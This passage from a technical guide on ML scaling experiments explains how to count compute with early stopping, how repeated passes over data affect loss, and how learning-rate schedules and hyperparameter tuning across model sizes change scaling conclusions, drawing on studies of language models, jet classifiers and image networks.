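Researchers can count the compute of an early-stopped run up to the checkpoint they kept, or over the whole run, including the later passes that showed the loss had stopped improving. Suppose the network of width 512 reaches its lowest validation loss after 12 passes over the 10,000 images, and the software ends the run after 10 more passes without improvement. Training to the checkpoint takes 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations and the whole run takes 8.8 × 10¹¹, 1.8 times as many. For a setting with its lowest loss at pass 100, the same rule adds only 10 percent. Counting the whole run therefore shifts the settings that overfit early further to the right than the others. With a fixed length of 500 passes, the whole run would take 42 times as much compute as training to the checkpoint in the first case and five times as much in the second.

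For a frontier, it makes sense to count only the compute used up to the chosen checkpoint, because anyone who knows the stopping point can repeat the training with that amount. The remaining passes were part of a search, like the tuning runs, and the researchers should report them separately. The compute for the whole run is more relevant to someone who will train only once on a new problem, because they won't know in advance when to stop.

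*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids choosing a single stopping point. For each model size and dataset size, it plots the lowest validation loss reached so far (the running minimum) against compute. The curve flattens once further training stops helping. The plot matches each result with only the compute used to reach it. However, each point before the end is a loss from partway through a run, not the final loss of a run planned for that length.

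The compute used to measure validation loss can also favour some settings over others, though this effect is smaller. Measuring it takes only a forward pass on each example, which uses a third as much compute as training on that example. With 5,000 validation images and one measurement after every pass through the training set, this adds 17 percent to the compute of a run on 10,000 images but only 3 percent on 60,000. Jeon and Van Roy leave this compute out because their validation set of 10,000 examples is small compared with the training sets at larger budgets, but at small budgets it can be a large share of the total.

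Validation loss is also noisy, so a run with more measurements is more likely to record a low value by chance. Shallue and colleagues note that this gave their small-batch runs an advantage. Researchers can reduce the problem by taking the same number of measurements in every run and by reporting the chosen checkpoint's loss on a separate test set.

### Checking the training length in a published plot

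The number of passes over the dataset for each setting is the most useful thing to look for in a paper. If a paper gives only steps, the number of passes is the steps times the batch size, divided by the number of unique examples. Many papers don't report enough to calculate this. Komatsuzaki listed seven well-known models and found no reported number of passes for three. For one of these, GPT-2, he could only suggest that it was 20 or 100.

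It also helps to check whether each curve is still falling where it ends, for example by comparing the final loss with the loss at half the final compute. If the last doubling of compute still lowered the loss noticeably, the setting had more to gain from further training. When only the wide networks are still improving, the plot underestimates the value of width. A flat ending doesn't prove that training was complete. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a network on 300 million images that still seemed to have stalled after eight GPU-weeks (one GPU running for eight weeks), but it had clearly improved after eight GPU-months.

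Readers can draw a vertical line through the plot and compare the curves' losses at that amount of compute, ideally repeating this at several amounts. If the ranking at the line differs from the ranking at the ends of the curves, the paper's conclusion depends on how long the researchers trained each setting. Some plots show only the final result of each run, but they may still contain pairs of settings with similar compute. In the 20-pass example, width 512 on the small set and width 128 on the large set use 8.0 × 10¹¹ and 8.5 × 10¹¹ operations. Comparing the two results shows whether that much compute lowered the loss more with a wider network or with more data, though the wider network took only 2,000 steps and the narrower one took 12,000.

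## What repeated passes over the same data are worth

Eight passes over 10,000 images take as much compute as one pass over 80,000 different images, but they usually leave the network with a higher loss. The gap depends on the model's size relative to the number of unique examples. A small network with plenty of data can keep improving for dozens of passes, while a large network with little data may start to get worse after four or five. If every setting gets the same number of passes, some train too briefly and others too long, so the differences between them partly reflect the number of passes chosen.

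### Repeats as discounted data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did about 400 training runs, varying the compute budget and the amount of repetition. The runs used models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. At a fixed compute budget, training for up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as training on only unique data.

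To describe longer runs, they changed the data term of the additive law. In place of D, the number of tokens processed, they put an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/R*))]

Here n − 1 is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that researchers fit to measured losses. The value of extra passes shrinks exponentially as n grows. When n − 1 is much smaller than R*, the expression in square brackets is close to n, so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. For large n, D_eff approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing.

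Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026) fitted this formula to their own language models and obtained R* = 7.75, so 4 passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over 3.5 times as much new data. The multiple is 5.6 for 8 passes and 7.6 for 16, and it never exceeds 8.75. On the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, they obtained R* = 23.8, which raises the multiple for 16 passes to 12.1. The discount evidently varies a lot between training setups.

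Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way. They worked out the compute-optimal model size for a single pass over U tokens and counted parameters beyond that size at a declining rate, so large models gain less on small datasets. Under both discounts, the predicted loss never rises with extra passes, but the actual loss does once the model overfits.

### Repeats as a penalty

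Lovelace and colleagues measured how much higher the loss is when a run repeats tokens instead of using new ones. They fitted the additive law to single-pass runs, used it to predict the loss of longer runs as if every repeated token were new, and subtracted the prediction from the measured loss.

The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 passes. The runs with more than one pass used only models of 25 million to 500 million parameters and datasets of 50 million to 800 million tokens. Every run used the same learning rate and batch size, and the reported loss is the final loss, without early stopping. Some of the penalty that the fit attributes to repetition could therefore come from settings that suited some runs better than others.

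The remainder grew with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model, and it shrank with the amount of unique data. The simplest law that captures this adds one term to the single-pass law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(nU)^β + P × (n − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens still reduce the data penalty, because the third term contains the total number of tokens processed, nU. But each extra pass also adds a fixed amount to the loss, proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. The constant P sets the size of this increase, and Lovelace and colleagues obtained P = 0.023.

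The gain from one more pass gets smaller as n grows, while its cost stays the same, so the loss has a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of passes:

n* = [βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With the fitted β of 0.43, the best number of passes, n*, is roughly proportional to N^−0.7 U^0.4, where N is the model size and U is the amount of unique data. Doubling the model size cuts n* by almost 40 percent, and using ten times as much unique data raises it about 2.5-fold.

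The one-term penalty accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the losses of the runs with repeated data, against 58 percent for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants reaches 99 percent:

penalty = P × (n − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The exponent δ is 1.68, so the damage grows faster than the number of extra passes. Doubling the extra passes multiplies the damage by 3.2, and doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2.5.

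It is uncertain how far this superlinear growth extends beyond the original setup. Repeating the whole experiment on more heavily filtered web text gave almost the same exponent, 1.72. On the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, however, δ was only 1.04, so the damage grew almost in proportion to the extra passes. The penalty laws still fitted those runs better than the effective-data formula did, explaining 94 to 96 percent of the variance, compared with 84 to 87 percent.

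### Three models with the same epoch budget

The one-term law shows how training for the same number of epochs affects models of different sizes. The table applies the constants from Lovelace and colleagues to three models trained on the same 100 million unique tokens.

| Parameters (N) | Loss after 1 pass | Loss after 4 passes | Loss after 16 passes | Best number of passes | Loss at that number |
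|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 5.04 | 4.21 | 3.81 | 32 | 3.76 |
| 125 million | 4.54 | 3.78 | 3.66 | 10 | 3.61 |
| 500 million | 4.26 | 3.76 | 4.68 | 4 | 3.76 |

No single number of passes gives a fair comparison of all three models. With four passes each, the largest model has a slightly lower loss than the others. Four is the best number of passes for that model, but it leaves the smallest model 0.45 above its own best loss. With 16 passes each, the largest model has by far the highest loss, 0.92 above its best. When each model gets its own best number of passes, the medium model has the lowest loss.

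The four-constant law ranks the models in the same order after 1, 4 and 16 passes, and gives the best numbers of passes as about 29, 10 and 5. The figure of 32 for the smallest model is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 16 passes.

### Training each law's best setting

A law that fits past runs closely can still predict new ones poorly. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the unique data and the compute, used each of three laws to choose the model size and number of passes that minimise the predicted loss, and trained the resulting models. The table gives each model's perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

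| Unique tokens | Compute | Single-pass law, repeats counted as new | Effective-data law | Four-constant penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

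The penalty law gave the best model every time. Its margin in the second row is small, but probably larger than the noise between runs, because when Lovelace and colleagues retrained two of these models, the perplexities changed by only 0.01 and 0.04. The models from the penalty law also had the best average score on 19 language tasks at all three budgets.

The gap is widest in the last row. The 2.2-billion-parameter model is almost twice as large as the largest model used in the fit, so this also tested extrapolation. Splitting the predicted loss into its terms shows where the advantage comes from.

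| Setting | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Repetition penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700M parameters, 10 passes | 1.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| 2.2B parameters, 3 passes | 1.84 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.92 | 2.88 |

The larger model has a larger penalty for processing fewer tokens, but the reductions in its other two penalties more than offset this. The repetition penalty grows with N at a fixed number of passes, but here the larger model must make fewer passes, because fixing U and C also fixes the product n × N at C/(6U). In the one-term law the penalty is P × (nN − N)/U, which falls as N grows if nN is constant. In the four-constant law it falls faster still, because the exponent on the passes is larger than the exponent on the size.

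The table also shows overfitting. Training the 700-million-parameter model on 500 million unique tokens for 10 passes instead of 5 doubled the compute and raised perplexity from 18.48 to 20.44. Stopping early would probably have avoided most of this increase, but the 5-pass perplexity is still worse than the larger model's 17.73.

### Why two studies gave opposite advice

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the reverse, spending the compute on smaller models and more passes when data are scarce. Lovelace and colleagues went back to the published runs and traced the disagreement to the single-pass law underlying the repetition formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken that law's constants from a fit to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, rather than fitting it to their own runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on the same source of text but with different preprocessing and training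 code.

Those constants fit the new runs poorly. They explained 71 percent of the variance among the 29 runs that made a single pass, which repeated no data. Refitting the law's constants to those 29 runs raised the figure to 99 percent.

The error then distorted the repetition terms. With the borrowed constants, the discount on excess parameters took effect quickly and made large models look like a poor choice. Refitting raised the best value of the constant that controls this discount from 5 to over 3,000, which effectively switches the discount off. The refitted law then favours larger models and fewer passes, as the penalty law does. The discounts had mostly been correcting a bad baseline. They raised the explained variance from 45 to 79 percent with the borrowed constants, but only from 86 to 93 percent with the refitted ones.

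This reanalysis comes from the proponents of a rival law, but the runs are public, so anyone can check it. It also shows that a small experiment grid needs its own single-pass runs. With a baseline from another study, an error in the floor or the data term can lead to a false conclusion about repetition.

### Weight decay changes the cost of a pass

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which discourages a network from memorising its examples. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with a weight decay of 1.0 instead of the usual 0.1, and the constant P fell from 0.023 to 0.007. With a weight decay of 3.0, P was 29 times lower than at 0.1.

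With a single pass over the data, stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget, and the fitted loss floor rose from 1.84 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. Standard weight decay therefore gives a lower loss until there is enough compute, relative to the data, for overfitting to matter, after which strong weight decay does better. For 250 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted losses for the two weight decays are equal near 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues checked this by training with the best setting for each weight decay.

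| Compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350M parameters, 6 passes: 23.38 | 350M, 6 passes: 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700M, 5 passes: 22.91 | 550M, 6 passes: 21.66 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3B, 2 passes: 23.13 | 1B, 6 passes: 20.34 |

The two perplexities are close near the predicted crossing. Beyond it, perplexity barely improved under the standard setting, even with more than three times as much compute, while it kept improving under the strong setting. Someone who had tried only the standard setting would have concluded that more compute stops helping on the 250 million tokens at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

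A weight decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.5 sooner when data are scarcer, at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations with 100 million unique tokens and at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ with 400 million. A single weight decay will therefore suit some dataset sizes on a plot and worsen the results for others. The effect of weight decay also weakens the case against the effective-data formula, which assumes that repeats lose value but do no harm. With a weight decay of 1.0, the formula accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the runs with repeated data, so it is a fair approximation when overfitting is weak.

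### The best number of passes at five model sizes

Researchers often choose the number of passes with a small model and then reuse it for a large one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested how well this works. They trained language models on a 100-million-token target corpus mixed with general web text, with the target corpus always supplying 80 percent of the training tokens. They did a separate, complete training run for each number of passes and measured each model's loss on held-out text of the same kind as the target corpus.

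For two of the corpora, the medical papers of PubMed and a collection of court decisions called Caselaw, they tried 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 48 passes at every model size. These numbers gave the lowest loss:

| Parameters | PubMed | Caselaw |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 |

The smallest model might have gained from even more passes, since 48 was the largest number tested. Training the 520-million-parameter model with the number of passes that was best for the 80-million-parameter model would have raised its loss by 0.85 on PubMed and by 2.49 on Caselaw.

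On a third corpus, Proof-Pile-2, which contains formal mathematics and code, 16 passes were slightly better than 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 were better than 16 at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, cross-entropy loss was 0.52 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16, on average across six pairs of runs. (Loss is in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms.) Six more pairs with new random seeds gave a difference of 0.51 nats, and loss was lower with 8 passes in all twelve pairs. The 8-pass runs also used half the tokens and therefore half the compute. Four passes were worse than 8 by 0.07 nats.

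The design doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The target corpus always makes up 80 percent of the mixture, so each extra pass over it also adds 25 million tokens of general text. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, each pass lengthens the schedule by roughly 240 steps, and a 4-pass run has fewer than 1,000 steps in total. Part of the gain from the early passes probably comes from the added steps and general text.

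In one control on Proof-Pile-2, Wang and Kanamori trained a 50-million-parameter model three times, each time on 4 billion tokens with the same schedule, and varied only the share of those tokens that came from the target corpus. The loss was 0.98 with 32 passes over that corpus and 0.75 with 16 or 8. Schedule length alone can't explain the harm at high repetition, although the runs with fewer passes also trained on more general text.

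Small models can help narrow down the best number of passes for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori fitted a curve with one falling and one rising term to the losses of the three smallest models, and fixed its predictions before they trained any 200-million-parameter model. The curve predicted that the best number of passes would be 9.7 for PubMed and 11.4 for Caselaw. Among the twelve numbers tested, the lowest losses were at 11 and 12. The same formula failed at 520 million parameters, where its prediction of 4 passes for PubMed missed the best loss by 1.4 nats.

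A less ambitious rule worked better. It extrapolated the loss separately for each of the seven numbers of passes and kept the three most promising for the large model. Those three included the best one at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Counting the small runs, this would have taken about 66 percent less compute than testing all seven at 520 million parameters.

Their measurements at 200 million parameters also show that a coarse search for the number of passes is good enough. On PubMed, the losses after 9, 10, 11 and 12 passes were within 0.02 of one another. Halving the number from 12 to 6 raised the loss by 0.14, and doubling it to 24 raised it by 0.60. It's therefore safer to err towards fewer passes, at least for runs without early stopping.

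### Jets and images

The pattern also appears outside language. *How to scale your HEP ML models* reports experiments in which jet classifiers trained repeatedly on a fixed set of jets, with early stopping and a learning rate and batch size chosen for each planned training length. A model with 31.5 million parameters did best with a 5-pass schedule on 10 million unique jets and a 17-pass schedule on a billion.

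The jet researchers fitted a law in which repeated passes count as fresh data up to a saturation point:

n_crit = n₀ × [1 + (T_U/(t₀ × N))^γ]

T_U is the number of unique tokens, and n₀, t₀ and γ are fitted constants. For models that are very large relative to the data, n_crit is about 4. Once the model has fewer than about half a million parameters per million unique jets, n_crit grows almost in proportion to the number of unique tokens per parameter. Passes beyond n_crit add a penalty that rises only logarithmically, because early stopping limits the damage.

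The direction agrees with the results for language models, but the constants differ. A model with 31.5 million parameters and 10 million jets has about 14 unique tokens per parameter. For a language model with the same number of tokens and parameters, the one-term law of Lovelace and colleagues would predict that about 50 passes are best, which is far beyond the range they tested. The jet classifier did best with 5. One likely reason is that a language model has something to predict at every token of text, while a jet of about 43 tokens has only one class label and some auxiliary targets. A rule of thumb for passes per unit of data therefore has to be recalibrated for each kind of task.

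The jet experiments also show how to recognise a schedule that is too long. If early stopping ends a run well before its schedule does, a new run with a shorter schedule will probably reach a lower loss. Validation loss began to rise at about the point where training loss fell below the value that an equally long run on fresh data would reach, since a model can only get below that value by memorising. In the best run for each dataset, training loss reached that value near the end of the schedule, so early stopping made almost no difference. Runs with longer schedules overfitted sooner, while the learning rate was still high, so early stopping kept weights from before the planned decay had finished.

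The jet researchers also studied how best to use additional compute when the number of unique jets is fixed, counting only the passes each run made up to its stopping point. At first, it is best to make more passes with a model close to the single-pass optimum. Once the number of passes reaches n_crit, it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes, as in the language experiments. Because the researchers used early stopping, the loss at worst levelled off with more compute instead of rising, although larger models did somewhat worse than smaller ones over part of the range of sizes.

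*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* shows that repeated passes over the data create differences between image classifiers of different widths. The networks used a parameterisation called μP, which scales the initial weights and the learning rate so that networks of different widths learn at a similar pace. In one pass over 5 million small images, all networks above a modest width followed nearly the same loss curve. In the ImageNet runs, which repeated the data, the curves diverged after about five passes.

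The effect was stronger with noisy labels. When half of the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, the test losses of networks of different widths moved far apart during long training, and some ensembles of narrow networks that averaged their predictions did better than ensembles of wider ones. With 200,000 correctly labelled images, the gaps in test loss almost vanished for the widest networks, even after many passes. Label quality therefore also affects how many passes a wide network can make before its test loss suffers.

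Data augmentation, which randomly alters each image every time the network sees it, delays the separation. Wide networks trained on heavily augmented ImageNet images stayed close together for four passes, about as they would have on new data. U should still count only the original images, but for the same U, repetition can begin to hurt later in an experiment that uses augmentation than in one that doesn't.

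### Choosing and reporting the number of passes

The most reliable way to handle these interactions is to tune the number of passes, like the learning rate, in every setting.

1. Train every setting for one pass. These runs provide the baseline for any fitted law and show how much width matters before repetition begins.
2. Train each setting again for 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes, with a separate run and a complete learning-rate schedule for each. The whole series takes 31 passes, slightly less than twice the compute of the 16-pass run alone.
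3. Extend the series if the best result is at its end. This will happen most often with small models on large datasets. For large models on small datasets, add a run of 3 or 6 passes near the minimum.
4. If early stopping ends a run long before its schedule does, replace it with a run on a shorter schedule.
5. Where the model is large relative to the data, repeat the best two or three runs with stronger weight decay.
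6. Choose the number of passes by validation loss and report the loss on a separate test set.

If the series takes too much compute to run on the largest models, the smaller models' results can narrow it to about three candidate numbers of passes. The best number usually falls as the model grows, so the candidates should include some below the small models' best.

The best run shows how low a setting's loss can go, but the shorter runs belong on the compute plot too. A large model that reaches its lowest loss with 8 passes over the data may still be on the frontier with 2 passes, which take a quarter of the compute.

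Authors should list the number of passes next to each point, along with the numbers they tried and whether the loss comes from the end of the run or an earlier checkpoint. If the best number was the largest they tried, they should say so, because the reported loss is then only an upper limit on the lowest loss that setting could reach.

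## Schedules and tuning that give each model a fair run

Two runs with the same compute can end at quite different losses, depending on the learning rate, how it changes during training, and the batch size. The best choices for all three vary with model size and training length. If every run uses choices that suit only one model size and training length, some of the gaps between curves are due to tuning.

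### End points and checkpoints

In most runs, the learning rate rises from near zero during a short warmup and then falls. The cosine schedule, the usual choice for language models, lowers it along half a cosine wave, typically to 10 percent of its peak. A high rate moves the weights quickly but also makes them jump around, because each step is based on only one batch of examples. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the loss drops.

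Halfway through the decay, the learning rate is still 55 percent of its peak. A checkpoint from that point hasn't had its low-rate phase, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there, which would have gone through the whole decay with the same compute.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* illustrates this with a series of runs of one model, each longer than the last and each with a learning rate and batch size tuned for its own length. The curve of each run touches the lower edge of the family only at its end and lies above it everywhere else. The honest curve for a model size therefore joins the end points of separately tuned runs. In symbols, the frontier contains two minimisations:

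L*(C) = min over N, T with 6NT = C of [ min over b, η of L(N, T, b, η) ]

Here b is the batch size and η is the peak learning rate. The inner minimum corresponds to tuning one setting, and the outer minimum to comparing settings.

Plotting each run's whole loss curve can favour small models. At a given amount of compute, a small model may be at the end of its schedule while a large one is a tenth of the way through, so the large model appears to need more compute than it does.

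*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), by Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, warns against extending a cosine run's loss curve past its end. The final drop in loss comes from the falling learning rate, which is then too low for much further progress. Raising the rate again makes the loss spike and recover slowly. Comparing a run's final loss with the loss at half the compute is therefore a fair test of whether training was unfinished only if the half-compute loss comes from a run planned for that length.

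### Cooldown branches

Matching a cosine schedule to each budget requires a separate run for every budget, whereas with a constant learning rate, one run per model size covers them all. In Porian and colleagues' experiment, the matched cosine schedules took almost twice as much compute as a constant learning rate.

Hägele and colleagues developed a compromise from earlier work on similar schedules. The main run keeps a constant learning rate after warmup. At each budget of interest, the researcher saves a checkpoint and starts a short cooldown from it, in which the rate falls to zero. The end of each cooldown gives one point for the plot, and the main run continues from the checkpoint at the constant rate.

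In tests on a language model with 210 million parameters, a constant learning rate followed by a linear cooldown over the last 20 percent of steps matched the cosine schedule almost exactly at several training lengths. The peak learning rate was tuned separately for each schedule. The best peak for the constant schedule was about half the best one for cosine, so changing the schedule means tuning the rate again. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.26 with cosine and 46.20 with the linear cooldown. The two schedules also gave matching losses for a model with 8 billion parameters, though only in a short run.

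A cooldown that sets the learning rate to the peak multiplied by 1 − √x, where x is the completed fraction of the cooldown, worked better than the linear one. This schedule halves the rate in the first quarter of the cooldown. Its advantage over the linear schedule grew with training length.

Lengthening the cooldown helped until it reached about 20 percent of the steps. In a run of 200,000 steps, 5 percent was enough to match a cosine schedule, which suggests that the number of cooldown steps matters more than their share of the run. Short runs in a small laboratory should probably use 20 percent.

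Lourie and colleagues saved checkpoints at each eighth of the main run and trained a branch from each one for 25 percent more steps, so the cooldown made up the last 20 percent of each branch's total training. The eight branches together use 1.125 times the compute of the main run, which brings the total to 2.125 times with the main run included. Eight separate runs of the same lengths would use 5.625 times. On the compute axis, each branch's total should include the main run up to its checkpoint as well as the cooldown. Counting only the cooldown would understate the branch's compute by a factor of five.

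In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu used branches for three of their four experiments. They trained 30 language models at a constant learning rate on short children's stories, using five model sizes and six dataset sizes. From each run they started ten cooldowns, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gave 300 final losses. They discarded the checkpoints from the constant phase because a loss before the cooldown isn't comparable with one after it.

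Their fourth experiment, on MNIST, kept the learning rate constant to the end and had no cooldowns, so every checkpoint is a valid end point for a run trained that way. This makes the comparison consistent, but the losses may be higher than with learning rate decay.

Averaging the weights over recent steps takes even less compute. When Hägele and colleagues averaged over windows of 500 steps, the loss at a constant learning rate improved a lot but stayed above the loss after a cooldown. With a cosine schedule, the averaged checkpoints came close to the results of shorter cosine runs.

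All the branches of a run share one peak learning rate and one batch size, and the best values of both depend on the budget. Lourie and colleagues therefore trained many configurations of learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters, and picked the best one at each budget. This halved the error of their predictions for a larger model, compared with following a single best run per model size. Adding the cooldowns reduced the error by 98 percent.

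### Why one learning rate can't serve every setting

In an ordinary network, the same learning rate has a larger effect as width increases, because each unit adds up more inputs and all their weights change at once. According to the jet researchers, the best rate can shift by orders of magnitude as a model grows. A rate tuned at width 128 may be far too high at width 2,048, and the poor result then looks like evidence that wider networks are worse.

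In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu trained MNIST networks with a learning rate of 0.003 at every width from 16 to 8,192. For CIFAR-100 image classifiers, they scaled the rate in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the width. The MNIST grid is otherwise unusually complete, but its results at the extreme widths could partly reflect how well 0.003 suited them.

The jet researchers measured the loss of a classifier with 6.7 million parameters over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, at training budgets from 4 × 10⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. As the budget grew, the best learning rate fell at a fixed batch size, and the best batch size rose at a fixed learning rate.

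### Parameterisations that transfer across widths

μP gives each type of layer its own multiple of a base learning rate, and the best base rate is the same at every width. CompleteP extends the method to depth, and Complete(d)P adds a rule for a kind of normalisation that some transformers use.

The jet researchers used the last of these with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. If a researcher tunes a network of width 256 and then trains one four times as wide, the weights between hidden layers get a quarter of the base learning rate and four times the base weight decay, so their product stays constant. The input weights, output weights and biases keep the base values.

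They checked the transfer by sweeping the learning rate at seven widths and at several depths, always with 20 million jets and batches of 500. The best rate was the same at every width, but it fell slightly with depth, roughly as one over the square root of the number of layers, so they added a correction.

### The jet-tagging recipe

Once the best learning rate no longer depends on model size, it depends only on the batch size b and the training length T, counted here in jets. The jet researchers fitted a formula to sweeps at a single reference model size:

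η* = η_base × (b/b_ref)^κ × (T_ref/T)^λ

The reference values are b_ref = 500 jets and T_ref = 20 million jets, so η_base is the best rate for a run of that size. The formula was fitted twice, once for a model that only classifies jets and once for one that also learns four related tasks, such as working out which particle tracks share an origin.

| Training objective | η_base | κ | λ | Effect of 4 times the batch size | Effect of 100 times the jets |
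|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 2.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.548 | 0.174 | rate × 2.1 | rate × 0.45 |
| All five tasks | 6.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.429 | 0.098 | rate × 1.8 | rate × 0.64 |

For the classification-only model, a run of 2 billion jets with batches of 500 should have a peak learning rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. With batches of 2,000, the best peak rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, almost the same as for the short run. If the batch size stays fixed, reusing the short run's rate for the long run would make it more than twice the best value. The formula holds only for runs with many steps.

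The two objectives differ more in batch size. For classification alone, the loss hardly depends on batch size unless the run has very few steps, so researchers can choose whichever size uses the GPU best. With all five tasks, the best batch size grows roughly as √T, where T is the training length. If the batch size grows this way, the best learning rate rises slowly, as T^0.10, whereas at a fixed batch size it falls as T increases.

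These constants won't carry over to other problems. The jet researchers list four other studies, with various optimisers and tuning methods, in which the exponent of the best learning rate against training length ranges from −0.28 to +0.31. The procedure is more useful than the constants, and it takes little compute. The transfer test and the searches for learning rate, batch size and shape made up 59 percent of their runs but only 2.4 percent of their operations, because most of these runs were small and short.

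### Small models need the most tuning

How much tuning is enough depends on model size. Lourie and colleagues trained language models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, with hyperparameters drawn at random. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warmup length, two constants in AdamW and one in the model's encoding of word positions. The ranges were wide, with the learning rate varying over four orders of magnitude. They trained more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes.

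They then asked what a researcher with a smaller tuning budget would have found. They fitted the additive law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, using the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 configurations per size, and compared its predictions for larger models with the best results from the whole search. With 4 configurations, there was no scaling pattern to fit. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the pattern was clear, but the predictions for larger models were poor. Only 256 configurations gave an accurate law.

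Good configurations are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations had a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The chance that a random search finds at least one such configuration depends on this share.

| Configurations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
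| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | over 99% |
| 64 | over 99% | over 99% |

The smaller model needs four times as many trials for the same chance of success. An experiment that gives every size the same light tuning therefore penalises the small models most. On a compute plot, their curves lie too high, and larger models appear to overtake them at a lower budget than they should.

The threshold of 0.1 bits per character is also loose. At about four characters per token, it is roughly 0.28 nats per token, far more than the gaps that often separate neighbouring settings. This helps explain why 64 trials still gave poor predictions, even though they almost guarantee a configuration within the threshold.

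Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning how many independent directions in the search space affect the loss near the optimum. This number fell to one in the largest models. In their theory, the distance between the best of M trials and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Doubling the trials therefore cuts the distance to a quarter when γ is 1, whereas halving the distance takes four times as many trials when γ is 4.

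A tuning error at one size also distorts the trend across sizes. Suppose a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes to the excess losses of four evenly spaced model sizes. If the smallest model's excess loss is 10 percent too high, the line is too steep, and its prediction for the next size up is about 5 percent too low. Under-tuning small models therefore makes scaling look more beneficial than it is. The same error in the second-smallest model wouldn't change that prediction, while in the largest it would make the prediction 10 percent too high. The slope of the line is most sensitive to tuning errors at the two ends of the range.

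A thorough search takes little compute when the models are small. If data grow in proportion to parameters, the compute of a run grows as the square of model size, so 256 runs at 4 million parameters take about a quarter of the compute of a single run at 134 million. The 256 runs come from a very wide search, and someone who starts from good defaults would probably need fewer. Lourie and colleagues didn't use μP, and they note that sensitivity might change differently with size if they had.

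### What separated Kaplan from Hoffmann

The best-known disagreement about scaling came largely from training settings that put small models at a disadvantage. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with language models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the exponent on two datasets of web text.

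| Method | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style training and parameter count | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer included in the count | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Learning rate, batch size and AdamW constant chosen for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The warmup in the Kaplan-style runs lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. For the smaller models, that was about as many tokens as the best run would have used in total, or more. These models had to train on extra tokens to get past the warmup, so the estimated best model size was too low at small budgets, and the exponent relating it to compute was too high. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it has parameters, which is 5 million for the smallest.

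Batch size had a similar effect. With 524,288 tokens per batch, the compute-optimal small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Tuning showed that the best batch size grows roughly as N^(2/3) and the best learning rate falls as N^(−1/3), so the largest model needs a batch about 32 times larger than the smallest model's and a learning rate less than a fifth as high. With small batches, AdamW also needed a higher β2, which averages the squared gradients over more steps.

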